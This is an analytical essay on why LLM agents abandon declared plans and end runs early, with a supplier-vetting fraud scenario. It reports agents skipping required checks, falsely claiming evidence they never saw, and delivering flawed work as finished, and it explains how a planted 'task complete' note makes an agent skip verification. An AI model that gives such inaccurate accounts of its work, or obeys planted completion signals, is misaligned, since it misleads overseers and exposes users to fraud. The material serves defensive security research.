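In the SWE-agent experiments, people wrote the plan, so the departures might have happened because the plan didn't suit the model. Oota and colleagues tested whether their Plan+ReAct agent, whose plan is only text in its context, carried out plans it had written itself. They used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and ran tasks with three random seeds where possible. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), and two web-browsing benchmarks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

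The agents usually failed to carry out all their steps in the declared order. The paper puts the share of runs that followed the full plan in order at 22–45% on the first two benchmarks and Mind2Web, although its results include a lower figure, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench. The share was higher on WebArena, at 42–68% according to the table of results and 66–69% according to the text.

These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scores from the program used for the full experiment matched theirs about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. It isn't always clear whether a series of actions carries out a sentence in a plan. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so skipping one step counts the same as abandoning the plan.

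Oota and colleagues stress that agents were less likely to keep all of a longer plan. On ALFWorld, agents kept every step in 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as kept only if every step is. If an agent kept each step independently and with the same probability, doubling the length of the plan would square the chance of keeping all of it.

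On Mind2Web, the results fit quite well with a model in which the agent has the same chance of dropping each step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps, so the model predicts about 15% for plans twice as long. The actual figure for plans with eight to ten steps was 10%. For Qwen3.6-35B, the predicted figure was 10% and the actual figure was 9%. The model can therefore explain the decline without assuming that agents become more likely to drop steps later in a run. On ALFWorld, the share of plans kept fell much faster than the model predicts. One possible reason is the limit of 24 actions per run, since an agent that has to search the house for an object may run out of actions before it reaches the end of a long plan.

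Writing a plan did little to improve task completion. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of tasks without a plan and 48% with one. On SWE-bench, its completion rate fell from 38% without a plan to 36% with one, and on Mind2Web, all three models completed fewer tasks with a plan than without.

In other executors, by contrast, the code follows the chosen kind of plan. With the best of these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 92% on ALFWorld and 44% on SWE-bench. That executor tries several candidate plans, usually three or four, and picks the best result, so the 92% does not measure what binding a plan achieves. The executor that follows a single fixed plan is a fairer comparison. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 56% on ALFWorld, a modest gain, and 37% on SWE-bench, hardly any gain. Gemma-4-26B gained far more on ALFWorld, from 15% to 52%.

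Controlling execution with code also didn't guarantee that the agent finished the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fixed-plan executor completed about 30% of its planned steps before it ran out of budget, and finished the entire plan in only 1% of tasks. Such an executor can prevent the model from skipping ahead, but the designer still has to decide what happens if the budget runs out before the plan is finished.

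### Would better models simply follow their plans?

Neither study tested the strongest models available when it was published, and a stronger model may well follow far more of its plans. If so, one might argue that the lack of enforcement is a problem that better training will solve.

This may be largely right for accidental omissions, but it doesn't follow for attacks. Let q(c) be the probability that the agent completes every required step when its context is c. A benchmark estimates the average of q over contexts that nobody chose in order to defeat the agent. An attacker chooses the context, within the limits of what he can plant, so the operator needs to know how low q gets on the texts an attacker can find. An agent could average 99.9% by never skipping a check on 999 kinds of email and always skipping them on one. Honest suppliers might rarely send that kind of email, but a fraudster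 who had discovered it would send it every time.

Experiments with other prompt injections support the distinction. Ye and colleagues attacked six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether plain or combined with standard jailbreaks. A new attack succeeded in 17% to over 80% of cases, depending on the model, even though they did not tune it to individual requests by trial and error. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap with new versions of AgentDojo attacks. These experiments measured leaks, harmful answers and corrupted content, so we can't infer from them how often a strong model would drop a planned step. But they do show that a near-perfect score on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to how a model handles inputs an attacker has designed.

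Ye and colleagues suggest that the gap arises from how models resist injections. A model can identify the source of the text, or it can match the text to attacks seen in training, and only the first method should carry over to new attacks. An injected completion signal may be hard to detect for a model that relies on resemblance, because legitimate emails often report that a check is finished.

Stronger models might also be less inclined to follow a plan exactly. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and keep it on hard ones, as competent programmers often do. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance as a signal during training and monitoring, and advise against maximising it. Skipping steps creates a security problem because the model decides which steps are unnecessary by reading the context. An agent that can stop vetting when the record shows a blocked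 supplier can also stop when an email claims that the vetting is over, unless it can tell which of the two sources is authorised to end the work.

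## How an injected signal makes an agent finish early

The note in the supplier's email can shorten the run only if four things happen in order: the runtime adds the email to the context, the model overestimates how much of the work is finished, the model replies with an approval instead of a tool call, and the runtime accepts that reply as the result. All four are ordinary agent behaviour, and preventing any one of them would keep the note from making the agent skip the checks.

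### From the note to the approval

The fraudster can count on the first event because step 1 of the plan is to read the request, so the runtime will pass the model whatever he writes.

The second event is harder to observe. A plan written as text has no reliable counter of remaining work, so the model has to infer its progress from the context. Let D be the claim that someone has done the checks, and N the appearance of a note saying so. A reader who weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule would compute

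odds(D | N) = odds(D) × P(N | D) / P(N | not D).

Suppose the odds that someone has done the checks are 1 to 19 before the reader sees the note, and such notes are twenty times as common when someone has done them as when nobody has. The note raises the odds to 20 to 19, slightly better than even. This would be a sensible update if the email were honest. But the fraudster sends the note because nobody has done the checks, so a ratio learned from honest email is wrong for his note. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training on ordinary text may well give it a similar tendency.

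The agent's own record should give it reason to doubt some claims in an injected note, such as a claim that it has already telephoned the contact on file when its context contains no such call. A claim that a colleague did the checks last week is more dangerous because nothing in the record contradicts it.

Planted text can also stop an agent without leading the model to conclude that the task is done. The model may follow an instruction to stop even though its reasoning still lists unfinished steps.

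The third event can occur at several steps, because the note stays in the context. After reading the email, the supplier agent makes four decisions at which it could answer instead of running the next check. If the note had an independent 10% chance of causing an early answer at each decision, the agent would skip at least one check in 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of runs. Real probabilities would vary from step to step. For example, suspicious invoices might weaken the note's influence.

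The runtime then accepts the approval because it contains no tool call. Other agents in the pipeline might object, but an early finish can prevent them from running. Bappy and colleagues counted how many hand-offs between agents a planted message passed through. Injected web content and false reports passed through four to six. Hijacked plans averaged fewer than two, because the run ended before the orchestrator had called most of the other agents.

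### What the attacker has to control

Planted text can enter an agent's context in several places, and some are much harder to reach than others.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | permission to post a comment or review, or money for an advertisement | the agent visits the page and acts on the text |
| Email or document | an address the agent reads, or write access to a shared file | the agent opens it and acts on the text |
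| Tool result | control of the service behind the tool, or of a tool the operator installs | the agent calls the tool and acts on the result |
| Sub-agent's message | control of the sub-agent, or of something it reads and repeats | the orchestrator accepts the report |
| Planner's output | control of the planner, or of something it reads | the orchestrator accepts the planner's claim that the work is complete |

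An attacker can easily inject a signal through a web page. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a web browser. They left comments on a travel site they had built, then asked the agents to do harmless work such as summarising a page. The supplier's email is even easier to deliver, because the fraudster chooses the recipient.

A search tool that hasn't been compromised can still return a malicious page, so the attacker only needs to control the page. Forging what the tool itself reports, such as whether a query found a match, is harder. Xu and colleagues mention doing this by compromising a third-party service or by publishing a malicious tool that users install. The company in the example consults the bank register because a supplier can't edit it. A fraudster who could forge the register's replies could make the check succeed, so he would have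 little reason to make the agent skip it.

A message from a sub-agent may carry text from outside. For example, a researcher agent may read a page and repeat its claim in a confident summary, which the orchestrator receives without the page. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that resisted a planted instruction carried it out when it came from another agent. They also describe an attack in which an impostor answers the retry after a failed call. This can happen because the frameworks they examined treat whatever process answers at a given position in the pipeline as the agent. This attack is more demanding because an outsider would normally have to break into the operator's systems first.

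Control of the planner is the strongest assumption in the table. An attacker with that much control could simply write a plan without any checks, and a planner that reads only the user's request gives an outsider no way in. Bappy and colleagues sent their completion signals through the planner in the plan hijacking experiment, so its results don't show how often text on a web page would have the same effect. For a web page, the probability is roughly

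P(an agent repeats the claim) × P(the orchestrator accepts it, given that it was repeated).

If an injected signal corrupted the report 30% of the time, and a corrupted report made the agent finish early 80% of the time, the attack would succeed 24% of the time. An experiment that starts with a corrupted report would measure only the 80%.

### What the signal gets the model to believe

Some injected signals indicate that the whole task is finished. These can make the agent skip every remaining step, because the model naturally writes the answer next. In the supplier example, the result is an unsupported approval.

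Other signals concern a single check, such as a claim that the bank has already confirmed the account name. The agent may then fetch the record, read the invoices and telephone the contact, but skip the register query. The run looks nearly complete, and the agent's summary may list the bank's confirmation alongside the checks the agent actually made. A fraudster who knows which check would expose him has good reason to prefer this kind of signal.

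A signal can also make the agent believe that it can't or mustn't continue, perhaps because a service has failed, a record doesn't exist or a policy forbids automated access. The usual damage is then a delay. An agent that believes the register is unavailable should report that it couldn't verify the account, which holds up an honest supplier but doesn't pay a fraudster. The outcome is worse if the agent treats the check as optional and approves the change anyway.

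A false belief that work is complete can make one agent stop early and another keep working. Shapira and colleagues list false confirmations of completion among their techniques, but say they aim to persuade the agent to perform extra verification steps. The effect seems to depend on both the progress the text reports and the next action it implies.

A completion signal can be a statement that neither commands nor recommends anything, which may also make it less suspicious than an order. When Shapira and colleagues phrased planted text as a recommendation instead of a command, OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, was less likely to warn of a possible injection or ask the user for confirmation. They suggest that the detection is more sensitive to commanding language than to subtle persuasion.

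### From fake completion to task abortion

False claims of completion are older than most of today's agents, but early attackers used them to start a new task. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences for agents, credits the "fake completion" attack to work that Willison published in 2023. It writes the attack as

x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ xᵉ,

where xᵗ is the original text, r is a fabricated response implying that the model has finished its task, xᵉ is the attacker's instruction, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The false response clears the way for the new instruction. Forced early termination needs only xᵗ ⊕ r, which leaves a filter that looks for the attacker's instruction with nothing to find.

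*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared five such attacks on language models. For example, a model's task might be to correct grammar, while the planted text asked it to detect duplicate sentences. On average, fake completion was second only to a combined attack, which also contained a false response. The combined attack was generally more effective on larger models, and the paper suggests this may be because they follow instructions better.

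These scores are only indirect evidence that the early-finish attack works. They measure whether the model carried out the attacker's task, so if a fabricated response only made the model stop, the attack would presumably count as a failure. But the scores do suggest that models often treat a fabricated response as the end of a task.

Defenders have used the same effect. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) adds a fabricated response after the untrusted text and then repeats the user's original instruction. This is meant to make the model treat the attacker's instruction as already carried out and return to the user's.

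Shapira and colleagues describe "task abortion", an attack much closer to forced early termination. It makes a web agent stop early because the agent believes either that the task is complete or that it must halt at once. In their classification, the attack affects every type of web agent and needs no login or special permission.

There is little evidence for task abortion specifically. None of the paper's worked demonstrations shows it, and the only denial-of-service attack demonstrated is an agent that refreshed a page until it crashed. In a further test, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, denial-of-service and phishing attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time, but the paper gives no separate figure for task abortion.

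Shapira and colleagues list detecting injections, training the model to resist them, and having several models vote on the next action as defences against task abortion. All three depend on models judging text correctly. Another of the paper's defences is a second model that sees only the user's task and each proposed action, so planted text can't reach it directly. The paper doesn't list this defence as covering task abortion, nor does it list user approval of risky actions, restricted permissions or logging of sensitive actions. All four respond only when the agent does something suspicious.

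### Making an agent run on

Planted text that can move an agent's stopping point should be able to make it earlier or later. Xu and colleagues studied the attack that delays stopping, which they call termination poisoning. They wrote ten kinds of planted text and tested them on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools. Some of the texts described a target that kept changing, while others claimed authority, demanded repeated verification or praised the agent for continuing. They ran each of eight models in the same ReAct-style agent five times for every combination of text and task, or 3,000 runs per model.

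On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps under attack as without it. In the results table, the model averages ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, although the paper elsewhere describes Gemini-3-Pro as the most resistant, at 1.72. The tools were simulated, with results generated to suit each task. This removed noise from broken pages and rate limits, but the agents might behave differently with real services.

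Text telling the agent that it was nearly finished made runs 2.42 times as long on average, so a favourable progress report doesn't always make an agent stop sooner. Kimi-K2-Thinking's runs were slightly shorter under three of the ten strategies, at 0.89 to 0.94 of their normal length. Differences that small may be noise, but none of these texts was meant to shorten a run.

Xu and colleagues also built LoopTrap, a program that adapts the planted text to its target. It runs the agent on a few trivial questions to learn what influences it, writes several candidate texts, tries the most promising one, and revises it if it fails. With LoopTrap, runs took an average of 3.57 times the normal number of steps, compared with 2.61 for the best fixed strategy against each model. For 86.3% of agent-task pairs, the program found at least one text that doubled the length of the run.

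The program had up to 20 rounds of three attempts to find that text, so 86.3% isn't the chance that a single planted page works. After each failure, it also read the agent's actions and reasoning. A stranger who posts a web page can't see those, though he could practice on his own agent. In the three cases the paper examines in detail, the agent dismissed generic text as irrelevant but kept searching when the text used the task's own names and terms. A completion signal in a supplier's email is already relevant to the task.

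Agents were generally harder to mislead on tasks with checkable answers. Texts claiming authority made runs 3.58 times as long on technology questions but only 1.68 times as long on mathematics, where the agent can more easily confirm that it has finished. Agents were also fairly hard to mislead on general-knowledge questions, so checkability doesn't explain everything. Still, the results suggest that a supplier agent would be harder to mislead if it could consult a clear standard for a completed check, provided that the email couldn't alter the standard.

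These results show that planted text can strongly affect when an agent stops, but they don't measure how often it would make the agent stop early. Several of the strategies gave the agent more work, so it may have run longer because it was following new instructions rather than because it misjudged its progress. To prolong a run, the text also has to keep the model requesting tools turn after turn, while a single reply without a tool call can end the run. A model that strongly tends to continue could still be hard to stop.

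### When tool output has a good reason to say stop

Ignoring every stop signal in tool output would protect an agent from false ones, but the agent would then work badly because some stop signals are real. A server may be closed for maintenance, an operator may want to interrupt a run, or a search may have found nothing. The agent has to respond to these messages without letting anyone who can imitate them stop it too.

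Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a standard notice that a server can use to ask an agent to withdraw. The agents were checking a server's health, a harmless task that took several commands. After the first or second command, they received the notice to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They mentioned the notice every time it appeared in the conversation and never when it appeared in the output, but either way they ran about two and a half more commands on average. With the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs.

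Timing also mattered. When the server asked agents at login, before they had started work, to withdraw, four of the five models tested complied in 55–100% of the runs in which they received the notice. GPT-4o was one of the four, so it doesn't ignore all such requests. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, planted text made GPT-4o run about three times as long. Some older models may therefore be easier to keep working than to stop, although the tasks and texts differed too much for a direct comparison.

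*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) stud​ies a search tool that can report a failed search. For 557 questions, the researchers removed the passages containing the answers from the index. An ordinary search tool still returned its best matches, however irrelevant. The modified tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, and the researchers counted how often the agent then declined to answer.

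The modified tool's effect varied widely between models. On average, two Qwen3 models declined to answer 23% of the time with the ordinary tool and 97% with the modified one. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28% to 57%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answered from memory, and their rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A system prompt instruction to say "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised these two models' rate by 16 points, though they still answered most of the questions.

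The signal's wording affected the models that did respond. Haiku's rate reached 81% when the tool also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A low-confidence warning above the usual search results had almost no effect on Haiku or the smaller Qwen3 model, perhaps because they still had passages to work from. Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search, almost never declined and instead searched more often. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, it claimed to have found something it had never seen.

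The refusals in the main comparison were true, so the models were right to obey them, and wrong answers from the Qwen3 models and Haiku fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. An attacker could exploit the same obedience with a forged refusal. Chandradevan and colleagues note that each false refusal makes a compliant agent withhold an answer it could have given. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would probably be harder to silence this way, and their greater response to the system prompt is desirable if operators should outrank tools. But they also disregarded true reports that the evidence was missing. Answering from memory gave the right answer to 39% of the unanswerable questions, mostly because the models already knew facts from Wikipedia. No model will remember whether a particular supplier changed banks last week, so an agent that finds the register empty and answers anyway has skipped the check, even without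 an attacker.

Defenders have also tried planting text in web pages to halt malicious agents. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested this defense with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. All four kinds of text also disrupted harmless agents, cutting GPT-5.2's success rate on 250 legitimate tasks from 79% to between 1% and 48%, depending on the text. Some of those failures were probably not early stops, since the text that left the rate at 48% halted GPT-5.2 in only 6% of malicious runs.

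Because models don't reliably obey a stop notice, Munirathinam had the runtime enforce it. A small program watched for the standard notice and ended the loop when it appeared. This worked in all 120 test runs across six models, whereas the models stopped by themselves in 23% of runs on the same task. But if the program reacts to a line of text in tool output, anyone who can write that line there can presumably stop the agent just as reliably. The supplier agent would at least end its run as halted, without issuing an approval. To prevent such halts, the operator would have to send the stop signal through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

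## How often agents stop early, by themselves and under attack

Agents often stop early when nobody is attacking them, so an experiment on planted text needs a baseline. If a supplier agent skipped the register check in 20% of ordinary runs and 30% of runs with a planted note, the note would account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. Several studies report rates for ordinary runs, but they define an early stop differently and use different denominators.

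### Early stops without an attacker

Much of this work builds on MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes MAST as 14 kinds of failure in three groups, based on more than 200 runs of seven frameworks. One kind is premature termination, in which an agent stops before completing the task. In another, the agent doesn't recognise that the task is complete.

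*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to its own agents' runs and reports 6.2% for premature termination and 12.4% for failure to recognise completion. These appear to be shares of all labelled failures, because the figures for thirteen of the fourteen failure types add up to 91.8%, which leaves a plausible 8.2% for the other type, missing or incomplete verification. If so, about one labelled failure in sixteen was a premature stop, but we can't tell from this figure what share of runs ended early.

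Figures from Cemri and colleagues' own data are also hard to compare across papers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,600 runs, while the other description gives about 200. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual failures because the percentages differ between revisions of MAST.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to teams in which each agent keeps a private context. Its counterpart to premature termination is "filing with a request outstanding". In the supplier example, the agent might email the contact on file and approve the change before the reply arrives. The log would show that the agent had started step 5, so a test that checked only for the outgoing email would pass.

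*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for whole runs. The study tested eight combinations of a model and an agent program on the same 100 scientific research tasks, for a total of 800 runs. In each run, the agent had to develop an idea, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review its own work. A separate judging agent then examined the logs, code and data as well as the report.

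Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up, or raising an exception, at the first sign of trouble in execution. The judge found it in 129 runs (16.1%) and flagged it with reservations in another 108. In one example, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, wrote that it was stopping and ready for the next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds without having written any code.

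| Model | Agent program | Premature termination | Shallow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | 10% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44% | 49% |

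The last column counts runs in which the agent stopped searching while important sources remained unread. This happened in 54.9% of all runs and is closer to what the fraudster wants from the supplier agent. One agent needed energy figures for making argan oil. When a search didn't find them, it used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead and finished the report. The models that rarely gave up altogether were no better at this. Sonnet 5 ended only 6% of its runs prematurely but searched too little in 61%.

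The 16.1% probably excludes some early finishes because the judge put them in other categories. In one run, the agent started its forecasting models in the background and asked the user what to focus on next. There was no user, so the question ended the run and the program killed the unfinished job. Fei and colleagues class this as a failure to interact with the environment. In another run, Sonnet 5 ended its turn while a model was still training, expecting the program to wake it later. It submitted no predictions, but the program recorded the run's status as "success".

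Other features of the study could have pushed the rates up. The judge normally had to list at least 28 problems per run, and at least five more after an automatic checker rejected a review, which may have encouraged it to find fault. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs (kappa 0.75), but that figure covers all 45 kinds of failure. Fei and colleagues give no separate figure for premature termination and have less confidence in the group of failures that includes it. They also ran every agent on a fixed budget of time and tokens, so some agents may have stopped because they were running out.

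An agent may stop before fixing a gap it has noticed in its work. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent wrote that its main finding was uninterpretable because the model it used for comparison was almost certainly broken, then opened the abstract with that finding. The review only added text to the context, and no code blocked delivery until the agent had addressed the flaw.

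### The TRAIL traces

Bappy and colleagues report a higher rate than Fei and colleagues, with early termination in 56 of 147 runs (38.1%). One of these was the run in which an agent with a six-step plan gave diamond as its answer after one failed search. The runs come from *TRAIL*, a dataset by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in which human annotators marked every error they found.

The agents in these runs were working on benchmark tasks, though Bappy and colleagues call the runs "production traces". According to *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, 117 of the runs used a manager agent that answered questions from GAIA and delegated searches to a second agent, both based on OpenAI's o3-mini. The remaining runs come from a single coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deshpande and colleagues gave this agent length limits and instructions to explore so that it would make more errors. A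 company's agents might stop early more or less often than these did.

TRAIL has no category for early termination, so the 38.1% depends on how Bappy and colleagues relabelled the errors. They kept an error only if an attacker could cause it, it occurred at the same point in several runs, and it damaged parts of the run beyond where it began. Of 836 errors, 452 met these conditions, and they labelled 57 of those as early termination. The paper gives no measure of whether a second person would have labelled the errors the same way.

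The count of early-termination errors may be too low. The four attack classes contain 154, 110, 57 and 131 errors, which add up to the total of 452, so each error evidently belongs to only one class. The early-termination count therefore omits the run in which the agent skipped all four planned retrieval steps, because the paper classifies that run as consensus poisoning. The third condition could also have excluded early stops that affected only the final answer.

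The larger problem is the assumption that an attacker can reliably trigger these failures. Bappy and colleagues' evidence for another class, agent substitution, also depends heavily on this assumption. It consists largely of repeated tool calls after errors, when an impostor could have answered in place of the real agent. They found this pattern in 83.9% of the coding runs, which had only one agent, and in 44.0% of the GAIA runs. An unguarded retry could give an impostor an opening, but it doesn't show that the impostor would succeed. Similarly, the diamond run shows that an agent may give up after a failed search, but not that a planted note would make it do so.

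### The hijacking experiment

To test whether attackers could cause these failures, Bappy and colleagues attacked their ten-agent pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn. Without an attack, the pipeline answered 80% of tasks correctly. For plan hijacking, they sent signals through the planner that the work was complete or the answer was certain. The attack succeeded in 81–86% of runs, depending on the model, and the pipeline then recovered the correct answer less than 10% of the time.

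| Attack | Counts as a success if | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | the planted text passes at least two hand-offs without a warning | 61–72% |
| Consensus poisoning | the orchestrator commits to a result without verifying it | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | plan compliance falls below 0.5 | 81–86% |
| Agent substitution | later agents accept the impostor's message and forward it | 76–78% |

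The experiment has no baseline for the hijacking rate. The paper reports the accuracy of the clean runs but not their plan compliance, and agents can answer correctly without following the plan. If compliance had fallen below 0.5 in 30% of clean runs, an 84% hijacking rate under attack would mean the signal changed the outcome in about 54 of 100 runs.

The high success rate is less surprising given that the signal passes through the planner, because the orchestrator is designed to stop when the planner reports completion. It is unclear which plan the researchers used to measure compliance. If the compromised planner never wrote a legitimate plan, they would have needed one from elsewhere, such as a clean run of the same task.

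The prompt injection results are closer to the supplier case, because that attack placed text in retrieved content and one of its forms was a false completion signal. But the paper averages the results for this form with those for two others, instructions that override the task and invented citations. Its success criterion is also poorly suited to completion signals, because one that ended the run immediately might never pass a second hand-off and would then count as a failure. Hijacked plans did average fewer than two hand-offs. The 61–72% could therefore understate how often a completion signal in a web page stops the pipeline, though the other two forms could also have raised the average.

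The paper calls prompt injection the most effective attack, although its success rates are the lowest of the four. The authors may have meant that it did the most damage, since accuracy fell most under prompt injection, but they cite the success rates. The ranking means little anyway, because each attack has a different criterion for success.

Hijacking succeeded more often than prompt injection but reduced accuracy less, possibly because the models could answer some questions without doing the planned research. If so, accuracy would understate the harm in a task like supplier vetting, where approving a supplier without checks is a failure even if the supplier is genuine.

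Recovery after hijacking is low partly because a run that ends early may never reach the reviewer, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have noticed the missing steps. Recovery was also below 10% after prompt injection, when later agents did receive the planted text and could have caught it. This is better evidence that reviewers built from language models offer little protection.

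The size of the experiment is uncertain. The paper describes 20 tasks and three versions of each of four attacks. With three models, that makes 20 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 runs, but the paper reports 1,080. Thirty tasks would give 1,080 runs, and would also give the 90 clean runs if each model ran each task once. Each model's hijacking rate is therefore based on either 60 or 90 runs.

### Does success depend on the architecture alone?

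Bappy and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's structure determines whether an attack succeeds and that changing the model makes no difference. Their formal argument runs as follows:

1. For each attack k, there is a rule Bₖ that a secure pipeline would enforce on every message m from one agent aᵢ to another agent aⱼ. Bₖ is 1 if the message satisfies the rule and 0 if it breaks it. For plan hijacking, the rule requires the executed steps to match the declared plan.
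2. An attack succeeds when a run reaches a point where the rule fails. For a pipeline G, the probability of success is S = Pr[Bₖ(m, (aᵢ, aⱼ)) = 0], with messages and hand-offs drawn from G.
3. The right-hand side contains no term for the model.
4. Success is therefore a property of G alone, and replacing the model leaves it unchanged.

The third premise is true of the notation but not of the quantity it describes. The models write the messages, so the probability of each message depends on which model the agents use. With M for the model, the equation should read

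S = Σₘ P(m | G, M, attack k) × [1 − Bₖ(m)],

where the sum covers all possible messages and, for simplicity, each message includes its hand-off. Suppose the planner falsely reports that the work is complete. One model might accept the report and answer in 90% of runs, while another accepts it in 10% and otherwise calls the researchers. The pipeline and the rule are the same, but S is 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

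The paper's own results also conflict with the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the most robust model, followed by Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini. The choice of model mattered much more in other experiments. Munirathinam's mid-task halt notice usually stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash but never GPT-4o. Fei and colleagues found premature termination rates ranging from 6% to 23% among six models, all running in Claude Code.

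Bappy and colleagues also report that success rates for prompt injection and plan hijacking differed by 0.25. That is about twice the difference between models on prompt injection, where the reported rates range from 0.61 to 0.72. They describe it as roughly four times as large because they put the difference between models at no more than 0.07, which is inconsistent with that range.

A larger ratio wouldn't establish the conclusion either, because all four attacks ran in the same pipeline. They differed in planted text, entry point and criterion for success. To measure the effect of architecture, the researchers would have had to run the same attack in different pipelines, for example one with an added program that compares the log with the plan. They didn't test such a pipeline.

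None of the three models protected this pipeline from a compromised planner, so an operator would probably gain little by switching from one to another. The highest and lowest hijacking rates differ by only five points, which could easily be chance with 60 or 90 runs per model. But with so few runs, the true difference could also be about 15 points. The result may not extend to models trained to distrust messages from other agents, since Bappy and colleagues chose models without explicit safety training for that situation.

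Similar results across models could also come from a weakness the models share. Fei and colleagues saw the same failures in all eight combinations and attributed them to the models. Bappy and colleagues saw similar attack rates with three models but attributed them to the pipeline. Neither study compared a system that enforces its plan with one that doesn't, so neither can distinguish between the two explanations. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether changing the surrounding software would help.

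The argument for outside checks is better if it accounts for differences between models. Let q be the probability that a completion signal makes the model answer early, and d the probability that an outside check then blocks the answer. The attack succeeds with probability q(1 − d), so better models also help by lowering q. With q = 0.84, a check that catches 90% of premature answers would reduce the success rate to 8.4%. A check that catches all of them would reduce it to zero for any model.

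Bappy and colleagues also say that a model can't perform the missing checks on itself because they concern messages between agents. This claim is too strong for plan hijacking. An orchestrator's context usually shows which agents it has called, so the model could detect that no researcher has run, but the operator has no guarantee that it will.

### What security scores leave out

The TRAIL runs got perfect security scores because of what the score measures. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 whether the agent had executed unsafe code or used a service that could harm the user's finances, reputation or personal life, so an agent that does nothing can get full marks. In one example from the instructions that Deshpande and colleagues wrote for automated judges, an agent reports the wind speed in Paris without looking it up. It receives 5 for security, but 2 for following instructions, 2 for its plan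 and 1 for reliability.

TRAIL can therefore register skipped work, and Bappy and colleagues overstate the case when they call these failures invisible to existing evaluation.

Prompt injection benchmarks have a similar gap if they count an attack as successful only when the agent does something forbidden. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Chang and colleagues adapted, records separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. A lower score on the user's task could mean that planted text stopped the agent, that the agent misunderstood the task, or that it noticed the attack and refused to continue. A researcher could add a test in which the attack succeeds if the agent skips a step, for example if the log shows an approval but no register query.

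Scoring only the final answer can miss the attack. If nine out of ten requests in a test come from genuine suppliers, an agent that approves every request without checking any will be right 90% of the time. Adding more forged requests would expose this agent, but scoring each required step would reveal the skipped checks even on genuine requests.

Language models have been unreliable at finding such gaps in long logs. When Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find and classify the errors in TRAIL, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right only 11% of the time. Three of the eight models couldn't fit the coding runs into their context. Judges newer than these early 2025 models may do better, especially if they can inspect more than the transcript. In Fei and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the failures that human experts had marked when it read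 only the transcript, while a judging agent that could open the run's files and execute code found 81%. If the required steps are known in advance, a short program can check the log for them without relying on a model's judgement.

### Early stops in deployed agents

In a deployed system, an early finish is hard to notice because it usually looks like a normal result. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that 75.17% of failures produced no error signal. The systems returned plausible but unusable answers, and the problems were apparent only when someone inspected the output. An unsupported approval in the supplier example could be even harder to spot, because the answer may be usable and even correct.

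Records of real incidents may over-represent agents that do too much rather than stop early. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from production deployments, which includes runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These failures tend to show up on a bill, while an agent that skips its checks costs less to run than one that completes them.

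Public reports of attacks may be skewed in the same way. None of the six documented attacks that Chang and colleagues analysed works mainly by dropping steps, but a skipped check doesn't leave the kind of evidence that a leaked file or an unauthorised command does. In the supplier case, the first visible sign might be the real supplier complaining that it hasn't been paid. The company would then need the runtime's log to find out whether the agent skipped the checks or ran them and misread the results.

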